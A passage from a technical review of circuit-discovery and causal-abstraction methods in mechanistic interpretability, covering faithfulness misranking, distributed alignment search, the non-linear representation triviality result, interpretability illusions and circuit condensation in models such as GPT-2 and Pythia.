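Replacing A also tests whether a circuit containing only B is sufficient, since A is everything outside that circuit. B passes this test even though it contributes nothing in normal operation.

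**Minimality.** In a circuit containing both components, each looks spare because the other can produce the answer alone. Removing both breaks the network.

Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality allows for backups. As Shi and colleagues explain, it counts a component as needed if removing it matters once some other set of components is gone. B meets this condition because it matters once A is gone. The test by Shi and colleagues removes one connection from an otherwise complete circuit, so B would count as unnecessary. Some of the apparent excess in the IOI circuit could therefore consist of backup connections. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on whether it should describe only the model's normal operation or also its response to damage.

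Causal scrubbing can reject the false claim that B alone does the task. A feeds into both B and the output, and the method resamples these two uses of A separately. If the two random inputs are s₁ and s₂, then B becomes x − s₁ and the output becomes x − s₁ + s₂. The output then has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. The correct hypothesis, that A alone does the task, passes every time.

### Context distortion and misranking

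In the example, replacing A changed the behaviour of B, the component under test. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A researcher isolates a circuit by replacing the signals around it, but those signals also feed into the circuit, so its components may no longer behave as they do in the intact model.

They studied whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, using two measures. Faithfulness F is the negative KL divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over validation prompts. Held-out behaviour Q is, on most tasks, the share of answers on new prompts that match the intact model's. A pair is misranked if one circuit has better held-out behaviour but the other has better faithfulness:

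Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

B is a better circuit than W, as judged by Q. To show that F can rank W above B even without a discovery algorithm, Geng and colleagues edited published circuits by swapping some of their connections or heads for others. On greater-than, F misranked 4.4% of the edited pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

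They then compared the circuits that four discovery methods returned on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and an acronym task. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs, followed by the average loss in Q from choosing the circuit with the higher F.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%, 1.8 points | 23.1%, 2.6 points | 44.1%, 4.1 points |
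| EAP-IG | 24.4%, 1.1 points | 46.2%, 1.5 points | 37.6%, 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6%, 0.9 points | 25.2%, 1.3 points | 39.9%, 1.4 points |
| SP, edge level | 13.2%, 2.0 points | 18.8%, 4.3 points | 42.9%, 11.8 points |

Choosing the wrong circuit under resampling usually lowers Q by only one or two points, so the resampling figures are less alarming than they sound. Geng and colleagues calculated Q from 100 prompts with three source inputs each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for these pairs, and random variation could explain many of the reversals between nearly equal circuits. The losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, especially for SP.

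To test whether context distortion causes misranking, they selected 100 pairs that remained misranked on both validation and held-out prompts, with a difference in Q of at least half a point. They kept the circuits fixed but restored some surrounding signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals to restore. A repair counted only if it corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and then on the held-out prompts.

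This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. The signals were grouped so that each group contained all the excluded connections into one node. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. At this level, the first successful selection typically contained one group of 17 connections.

The result is good evidence that rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but 96% does not estimate the share of misrankings that context distortion causes. The pairs were a selected sample, and the search had many chances to succeed on each one. Restored signals can also give a circuit information that it would not compute itself. A useful control would be to measure how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. If it did so nearly as often, the experiment would show that these rankings are fragile, not that restoring the signals corrects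 them.

Q is also a problematic measure because Geng and colleagues calculate it under resampling. A circuit that scores better on Q gives more matching answers in an altered context, but it may not be closer to the intact model's mechanism. When F also uses resampling, the same kind of distortion affects both measures, and much of their disagreement could arise because one compares probabilities and the other compares top answers. When F uses mean or zero ablation, the disagreement shows that the ablations favour different circuits, but Q favours resampling by construction.

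Geng and colleagues offer some evidence that Q measures what it should. The reference circuits in ten strictly trained models score between 97.3% and 100%. For the published IOI circuit, Q falls from 99.0% to 66.2% when they swap a fifth of its connections, and to 47.7% when they swap three quarters. The docstring task is less reassuring, since the published circuit scores only 34.0% and circuits from edge-level SP average 37.2%.

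The yardstick weakens the claim that circuits further from the true mechanism score higher on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues themselves limit that claim to a failure in reproducing behaviour. The narrower finding, that reasonable tests can give conflicting results for circuits of equal size, still holds. In models with known circuits, ranking circuits by their overlap with the true one would provide a yardstick that doesn't depend on any ablation.

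### A sparse circuit for subject-verb agreement

Replacing the parts of a model around a circuit sometimes leaves the circuit undisturbed. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The key to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "is" to "are". They measured this preference with the agreement gap, which is the average log of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The gap was 3.48 for the intact model, meaning that the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

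The circuit has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and mostly respond to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

Yao and colleagues first mean-ablated the circuit, which reduced the gap by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. They then replaced the circuit's activations with those from a matching sentence with the opposite number, and the gap became −2.29. The swap produced 83% of the change needed for a complete reversal to −3.48. They call this figure sufficiency, but the rest of the model stays intact, so it measures how well the circuit controls the answer.

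Another experiment comes closer to testing sufficiency as defined at the start of this section. It left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other MLP activations at the subject in layers 1 to 12 and at the last position in layers 14 and 15. The replacements for each test sentence came from 20 random donor sentences.

| Replacement | Agreement gap |
|---|---|
| None | 3.48 |
| Donors with the same number | 3.68 |
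| Donors with the opposite number | 3.54 |

If the replaced activations carried much information about grammatical number, donors with the opposite number would push the model towards the wrong verb. The gap differs by only 0.14 between the two kinds of donor, about 2% of the 6.96 difference between the intact model's gaps on singular and plural versions of a sentence. This is strong evidence that, within those layers and positions, the 18 neurons include nearly all the MLP activity that matters for agreement.

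The experiment did not replace the other attention heads, the first MLP block, or neurons at the preposition ("to" in the example), so it does not show that the circuit could do the task if everything else were replaced. Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. They report that one of those heads and the preposition neurons also carry information about number.

They don't claim the circuit is minimal either. They pruned 21 candidate neurons to 18 and kept some that oppose the correct verb. Ablating five of these together increased the gap by 24.7%, so selecting only components that help the model answer correctly would have left out part of its computation. The circuit also controlled agreement well in natural sentences from Wikipedia, where the swap achieved 82% of the possible change. The effect fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, perhaps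 because the neurons at the last position work mainly when the verb directly follows a noun.

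## What a passed test shows when the alignment is searched for

In interchange intervention training (IIT), the researcher decides in advance which component will hold each variable. In a pretrained model, nobody knows where a variable is, or whether a single component holds it, so the researcher has to search for an alignment that passes the swap test. The search may succeed because the model uses the variable, or because the search had enough freedom to find a passing alignment even if the model doesn't use it.

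### Distributed alignment search

Early studies tried one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it fails if the model spreads a variable across neurons that also do other work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. One swap works as follows:

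1. Run the model on the base and source inputs and save the activation vector at one chosen place, such as one layer at one token position.
2. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix R. Each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of all the old ones.
3. Replace k of the base vector's new coordinates with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the model run on it.

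If the columns of W are the k chosen directions, the whole swap is

h_new = h_b + W·Wᵀ·(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. Gradient descent adjusts R until the output after the swap matches the algorithm's output. The loss is the one used in IIT, but the model's weights stay frozen. The researcher still has to choose the place and the number k.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another small network for "x and y":

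h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y

h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. One possible alignment assigns x to h₁ and y to h₂. Taking h₁ from (true, true) and h₂ from (false, true) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 93.75%. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden vector back recovers x and y exactly. In those coordinates, all 32 swaps succeed.

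In a trained network, the difference can be much larger. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer to compare two pairs of shapes. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, so they are weak evidence of how well the alignments hold on new inputs.

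### The variable or its ingredients

A model can get a perfect score without having computed the variable at the chosen place. For example, a hypothetical network that adds three digits could have L1 = a, L2 = b, L3 = c and output L1 + L2 + L3. The algorithm computes S = a + b first, and S is aligned with L1 and L2 together. Replacing both with their values from another input gives a′ + b′ + c, exactly as the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100% even though no part of the network adds a and b before the final sum.

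Geiger and colleagues found something similar in BERT. They fine-tuned it to predict whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable representing whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could swap the identity of the first word alone with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words, and the model compared them later. The same check on the shapes network scored about 50%, which is chance, so that network does seem to store the result of each comparison.

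This check takes little work and should be routine. Without it, high IIA shows only that the rest of the model responds to the swapped part in the same way that the algorithm responds to its variable.

### Alpaca, the first large-scale use

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply DAS to a large general-purpose language model, an application now mainly of historical interest. It studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

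The prompt gave Alpaca two amounts and then an item's price, with instructions to say yes only if the price fell between the two amounts. It answered correctly 85% of the time. The table lists four algorithms that would solve the task and the highest IIA found for each across the layers and token positions tested.

| What the intermediate variables record | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation, approximate |
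|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. The better evidence for this is that the alignments transferred. A rotation trained with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 did just as well with 2.51 and 5.51. Rotations also kept an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

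Such checks matter because the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million parameters. When Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a randomly initialised model of the same size, IIA reached 69% at some positions, although always giving the most common answer would score 66%. They also found a subspace that made the random model output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". On the transfer tests, the random model's IIA fell to 0%.

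Geiger and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this. DAS could not find a good alignment in a small random network, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. Although DAS can only use rotations, a large enough random network gives it many directions to choose from.

### Any network, any algorithm

Causal abstraction does not itself require the alignment map, the function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates, to be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. Their argument has these premises:

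1. The alignment map at each layer may be any bijection, meaning any function that pairs each activation vector with exactly one set of new coordinates.
2. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text and for digital images.
3. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
4. From any layer, the remaining layers can produce every possible answer if given a suitable activation vector.
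5. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
6. The network already solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task is therefore an abstraction of the network, as judged by interchange interventions. The theorem covers only networks that give the right answers, so the slogan "any network, any algorithm" is too broad.

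Most of the premises are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the third almost always holds for randomly initialised transformers with unlimited numerical precision, and they found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million in their small trained networks. The fourth can fail in theory, because some language models cannot rank every token first, but this seems rare in practice. This premise is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because the activation vector it requires need not be one that any input produces.

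The first premise carries most of the weight. Anyone who accepts it has little room left to resist the conclusion.

### The proof as a lookup table

A small invented example illustrates the construction. A network adds three digits in a single step and has two hidden neurons. The first holds the total a + b + c and supplies the output. The second holds the three digits read as one number and affects nothing. On input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 6 and 123.

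The algorithm computes S = a + b and then adds c, which this network never does. We can still define an alignment map that turns the hidden state (6, 123) into the new coordinates (123, 123), and does the same for every other input. We then align S with the first coordinate, which determines a + b because it identifies the input.

Swapping the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives the coordinates (456, 123), which no input produces. To continue the run, the map has to turn these coordinates back into a hidden state, and nothing so far restricts which one. The algorithm's answer is 9 + 3 = 12, so we can choose a hidden state whose first neuron is 12. We can set the second neuron to 1,456,123, a value that never occurs normally, with a different value for each pair of inputs. The network then outputs 12.

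Doing this for every pair gives an IIA of 100%, even though the network never computed a + b. The score is perfect because the alignment map stores the right answer for each swap. A different table of answers would make the same network pass the test for the algorithm that adds b and c first.

Sutter and colleagues show that this always works under their premises. Because the inputs are countable, a map can give each ordinary hidden state new coordinates, any one of which identifies that state. Swapping coordinates between states then creates only countably many new combinations. Uncountably many hidden states lead to any given answer, since a small enough change to one such state leaves the answer the same, so there is always an unused state with the right answer. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer when the algorithm's variables lie at different depths.

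### Random language models that pass

A proof that a map exists does not show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They varied the networks' size to make the maps more or less flexible.

On the shapes task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS study. With the flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The best maps exceeded 80% IIA even for randomly initialised networks.

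The next experiment used indirect object identification (IOI) and four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records in one variable whether the giver is the first or the second of the two names, then outputs the other name. Only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

The flexible maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, even before the model could do the task. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in parallel with the model's accuracy.

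The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they cannot do the task. They can still pass the test because a swap between two different sentences, even ones with the same value of the variable, puts the new coordinates in a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can then supply either name. Only swapping a sentence with itself would reveal the model's own wrong answer, and random sampling almost never pairs a sentence with itself. IIA should therefore be reported beside the model's accuracy without swaps, as it is in the paper.

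The maps could not fit every algorithm. On the shapes task, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm whose variable is the first shape itself. A flexible map could fit that algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55% even on the training data. The lookup table that would fit them all exists, but these maps were too small to represent it.

### Ways to restrict the search

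One reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. A rotation applies the same matrix to every activation, so it can't store a separate answer for each pair of inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. They object that the restriction assumes models encode variables linearly, and there are counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which a language model arranges in a circle. A linear search could miss those variables.

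Requiring the alignment to be linear also doesn't always determine whether a network implements an algorithm. The earlier network with L1 = a + b + c, L2 = c and output L1 matched the two-step algorithm in the new variables L1 − L2 and L2, which is a linear change of coordinates but not a rotation. No rotation of L1 and L2 gives a perfect match, because a swap along a direction (w₁, w₂) would need w₁² = 1 and w₁w₂ = −1, which is impossible for a direction of length 1. Two linear searches can therefore give different answers about whether this network implements the algorithm, and the definition of causal abstraction provides no basis for choosing between them.

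Another reply is to require that the alignment work on new kinds of input. In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even flexible maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, a flexible map still had perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well. Similarly, the random model in the Alpaca study scored 0% on its transfer tests.

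This seems the most useful of the available replies because it separates trained from random models without assuming anything about how they encode information. However, it has no natural threshold, so someone has to decide how different the new inputs should be. A map flexible enough to learn the task in general could also pass the test on new names. Methods that use non-linear maps, such as the one in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, especially need this kind of random-model control.

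The researcher can also fix the alignment before looking at the results. When variables are aligned with whole neurons or components, the alignment map is the identity, which leaves the activations unchanged, so there is nothing to fit. Constructive abstraction was originally defined in this setting. This approach can miss variables spread over many neurons, which DAS was designed to find.

### Why IIT and strict training escape the argument

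IIT and strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) use a fixed alignment, usually to whole attention heads and MLP blocks. After a swap, the network's own later layers compute the answer, with no separate map that could turn an unusual combination into a convenient hidden state. In the lookup-table example, an ordinary swap of the first neuron would give 15, the source's total, so the network would fail the test.

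Sutter and colleagues' result does not undermine the claim that IIT changes how a network works. Training adjusts millions of weights, so a network could in principle learn something like a lookup table, but that table would be part of the network and would operate whenever someone swapped the components involved. With a flexible alignment map, the table is part of the researcher's measuring instrument, and the network never uses it in normal operation.

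The weaker doubts remain, since a component trained to hold a + b could instead hold a and b separately, with a later layer adding them. The alignment also needs to be fixed first. Trying hundreds of assignments on a trained model and reporting the best restores some of the freedom to fit, although far less than a flexible map provides.

### Subspaces that work only when swapped

Even a linear alignment can change a model's output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, swapping a subspace may activate a parallel pathway instead of directly controlling the intended feature.

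A network with three hidden neurons shows how this can happen. For every input x, the neurons have values D = x, Q = 0 and A = x, and the network outputs A + 2Q. In normal operation, the output therefore comes entirely from A, and D has no effect on it. Suppose an intervention now swaps activations along the direction halfway between D and Q.

| State | D | Q | A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
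| Source input, x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After the swap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After the swap, with Q reset to 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs differ in D, so the swap moves the activation along the chosen direction, and half of that movement changes Q. The output becomes 3, as it should if the direction held x. This works for every pair of numbers, so IIA is 100%. Swapping A alone would also score 100%, so IIA can't be used to distinguish the chosen direction from A.

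Wu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind DAS, published a reply in 2024. They argue that the reported illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating subspaces rather than a basic flaw in the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. The direction through D and Q has a real effect that someone could use to steer the network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally computes x. For that second purpose, the last row of the table suggests holding neurons at values they normally take and checking whether the swap still works. Liu and Chen ran this type of test on four pretrained models and found that standard interventions rarely depended on neurons outside their normal range. However, their test could barely detect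 abnormal combinations of normal values, so it doesn't rule out subtler illusions.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even without a flexible map, a network can pass the test perfectly for two algorithms that add the inputs in different orders, while following neither order. The network with L1 = a, L2 = b and L3 = c passes for the algorithm that adds a and b first when S is aligned to L1 and L2. It also passes for the algorithm that adds b and c first when their sum is aligned to L2 and L3.

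Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every valid explanation. When they started from circuits, they found several that reproduced the network's behavior without error, and each had several possible interpretations. When they started from algorithms, they found several that aligned with the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

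*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) reports a related result for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. Only the frequency of the words varied, across four bands and a mixed control. Running ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either one, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four larger models. A researcher could easily conclude from these differences that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

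Further tests suggested otherwise. Connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the other conditions. Only 1% to 2% of these connections reappeared in every repeated sample. In the four larger models, the connections common to most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also gave no sign of different computations. The tests could detect a real difference, since they did so in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

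The study compares connections between whole components, so it could have missed specialised features inside a head. Running the circuit with all of the chosen components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid most of these differences.

These two kinds of non-uniqueness call for different responses. If several circuits carry out one computation through overlapping connections, a researcher can run the search repeatedly and keep what recurs. If incompatible algorithms pass the test, repeating the search won't help, and the researcher needs a more detailed hypothesis or a swap for which the algorithms give different results. In the adding network, swapping L1 alone changes only a, which shows that a and b are still separate at that point. Strict training shows that the network matches the chosen algorithm, but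 other algorithms may match the network too.

### Faster localisation with optimal transport

DAS needs a new rotation for each place a researcher tests, which takes a lot of compute in a model with many layers and token positions. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down the places to test by comparing the effects of swaps.

For a set of base and source pairs, their method records how the algorithm's output changes when each variable is swapped. It then records how the network's output probabilities change when each candidate site is swapped. A site can be a whole layer, a group of neurons or a few principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). If a site holds a variable, the two records should be similar.

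The method matches all variables to all sites at once with optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost is the squared distance between two records. The result is a set of weights that says how strongly each variable corresponds to each site. To intervene on a variable, PLOT takes the K sites with the largest weights and sets

h_new = h_b + λ · Σ wⱼ·Wⱼ·Wⱼᵀ·(h_s − h_b)

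This formula sums the DAS swap over sites j in a single layer, with weights wⱼ that add up to 1, and multiplies the sum by an overall strength λ. PLOT uses one set of input pairs to determine the weights, a second to select K and λ, and a third to measure IIA. It can also work in stages, first choosing promising layers or tokens and then searching inside them.

On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS's accuracy without training a rotation. When they used PLOT to choose the places and DAS to find the directions, they got close to full DAS's accuracy in about a twentieth of the time. On a binary addition task, this combination was about 3.6 times as fast as full DAS.

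The direct version has another advantage given the triviality result. It selects among existing neurons or principal components and tunes only a few settings, which leaves much less room for a spurious alignment than training a matrix with millions of parameters does. Chang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the triviality problem, and they note that high IIA on the tested pairs doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

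### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

Searches in real models often end with an intermediate IIA, which is hard to interpret. A score of 78% could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to tell:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
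2. Find a candidate alignment, with DAS or another method.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (p and q) or r, where p, q and r are simple facts about whether tokens in the input match. DAS found an early site with an IIA of about 78% for the final answer. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "p and q" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, which explains the 78%.

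One would expect this if the site held only r. With p, q and r each true half the time, swapping r alone would give the predicted answer in 81% of random pairs, close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then added "p and q" as a variable, repeated the procedure and recovered p as a separate step. They conclude that the model computes (p and q) or r, not the equivalent (p or r) and (q or r).

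Another test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct prompts that list ten people with the objects they use and then ask about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

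A high score within a group can also provide almost no evidence for the alignment. In the third experiment, DAS-style training to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the language spoken in a city reached an IIA of only 14.3%, but the method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with IIA around 98%. If two cities share a language, swapping the language should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass. The same is true of the group in the logic task where "p and q" is always true, since the answer there is always "true". Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace fails to represent language in general. Anyone who uses the method to claim that an abstraction holds on part of the input space should report how many swaps within that part were supposed to change the answer.

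## Retraining a model so that a behaviour fits in a small circuit

Circuits found in a frozen pretrained model are often large and hard to check. SIIT gives a small, known circuit, but in a tiny model that performs one task. An intermediate approach is to retrain a pretrained model slightly, until one of its behaviours runs through few connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this for language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

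A circuit's size limits which tests a researcher can run. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all and see whether a smaller circuit produces the same behaviour. This is infeasible with 400 connections, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets.

### The objective and the loop

The method treats each attention head and each MLP block as one component, which gives 2,041 possible connections in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. Every clean prompt has a corrupted partner of the same form but with a different right answer. A gate z on each connection is either open (1) or closed (0). An open gate passes the earlier component's activation on the clean prompt, a, and a closed one passes its activation on the corrupted prompt, ã. Component r therefore receives

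x_r = Σ [z_wr · a_w + (1 − z_wr) · ã_w]

where the sum runs over all components w that come before r. The aim is to

minimise ‖z‖₀ over z and θ, subject to acc(z, θ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05 and ρ(θ) ≤ 1.05

‖z‖₀ is the number of open gates, acc(z, θ) is the task accuracy with only those gates open, and acc_full is the full model's accuracy. θ stands for the weights of a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to weight matrices that otherwise stay frozen. ρ(θ) is the adapted model's perplexity on other text divided by the original model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the last condition limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

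Ordinary circuit discovery chooses only z. Here θ can change too, so the model can move a computation onto the connections that remain. There are far too many gate settings to try, so the method works greedily:

1. Score every open connection with EAP-IG, the gradient-based estimate of what a swap would do.
2. Close the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the output through the open connections matches the original model's output on the clean prompt. The loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions.
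4. Check the result on separate validation prompts. The circuit and the adapted model with every gate open must both stay within the accuracy limit, and perplexity must stay within its own. If they do, keep the cut and return to step 1. Otherwise restore the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

Step 3 trains the adapter to match the original model's output, including its mistakes. If it were trained on the right answers instead, it could relearn the task through whatever connections were left. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that matching the output distribution still constrains only the outputs, not the internal computation.

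### How small the circuits get

The experiments cover four behaviours (IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and docstring completion) in eight models, with three random seeds each. The main baseline is the smallest circuit that EAP-IG finds in the frozen model at comparable accuracy. The condensed circuit is smaller than this baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The last three columns give accuracy with every gate open, with the condensed circuit removed, and with equally many random connections removed.

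| Behaviour | Times smaller than frozen | Connections kept, range across models | Intact | Circuit removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 4–169 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 5.1 | 125–1,054 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 18.2 | 3–404 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 2.7 | 3–1,877 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The gain from retraining depends heavily on the behaviour. On docstring completion, accuracy was still perfect when the perplexity limit stopped the pruning. The condensed circuit is larger than the frozen one in only two cases. It has 453 connections against 240 for agreement in GPT-2 small, and 1,877 against 798 for docstring completion in Qwen3-0.6B.

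Most of the reduction in circuit size comes from changing the weights. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without weight updates, the circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task followed by an EAP-IG search produced circuits roughly half the size of the frozen-weight ones, but still 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

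Another control trained the gates and the adapter together, without the loop. This produced no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but in five of the other 12 the circuit was smaller than the condensed one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuit had 5 connections, compared with 58 after condensation. Both numbers depend on the retraining, so neither is a fact about GPT-2 itself.

The connection counts also depend on what information the closed connections still carry. In the induction task, a pair of words A B appears four times before a final A, and the corrupted prompt replaces every B with another word. The repeated pattern is the same in both prompts, so the closed connections still indicate where to look. The open ones only have to carry the identity of B, which is probably why three can be enough in Gemma-3-1B. Mean ablation can remove such information, and under it a 64-connection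 docstring circuit in the same model scores zero. Frozen circuits that close a similar share of connections are similarly fragile.

### What exhaustive tests found

Nineteen of the 96 runs produced circuits small enough to test every subset. Eleven of these were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset kept accuracy within the limit. Seven others had one to three spare connections, and the last kept 12 where 3 would have been enough. The exactly minimal circuits had a median of three connections, and none of the 19 circuits was for agreement.

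Larger circuits seem to depend less on any single connection. In the typical circuit, only 3% to 15% of connections, depending on the behaviour, lowered accuracy by at least five points when removed individually.

Senthil Kumar also removed each pair of connections in turn in 48 of the circuits, and compared the joint damage with the sum of the damage from removing each connection alone. The two differed for at least one pair in every circuit, and a typical connection interacted with about seven others. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint damage was less than the sum. Connections in series behave this way, because once one is removed, removing another does no further harm. With backup components, the joint damage is greater than the sum, as it was for the IOI name movers, so backup doesn't seem to be the main source of strong interactions in these circuits.

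### The swap test on IOI

The condensed circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small can be checked against a published algorithm. It contains 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. A frozen circuit of the same accuracy needs 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26. Condensation therefore keeps a sufficient part of the published mechanism and drops the rest, including three of the eight backup name movers.

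The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal that indicates which name to avoid. The swap test replaces this signal with the one from another prompt. According to the algorithm, the answer should then flip. The table gives IIA for this swap, for a swap of the name movers' output, and for a control that applies the first swap to heads without a published role.

| What is swapped | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified model |
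|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition signal | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Control heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last figure in the S-inhibition row, 0.645, is good evidence that GPT-2 uses this signal, since the control is close to zero. But GPT-2's output differs from the algorithm's prediction on more than a third of the pairs. The most likely reason is that the name movers also receive information about which name to avoid through other routes, which still carry the base prompt's information after the swap. With this alignment, the published algorithm is only a rough abstraction of GPT-2, and it fits the condensed circuit much better than it fits GPT-2, which the circuit is supposed to explain.

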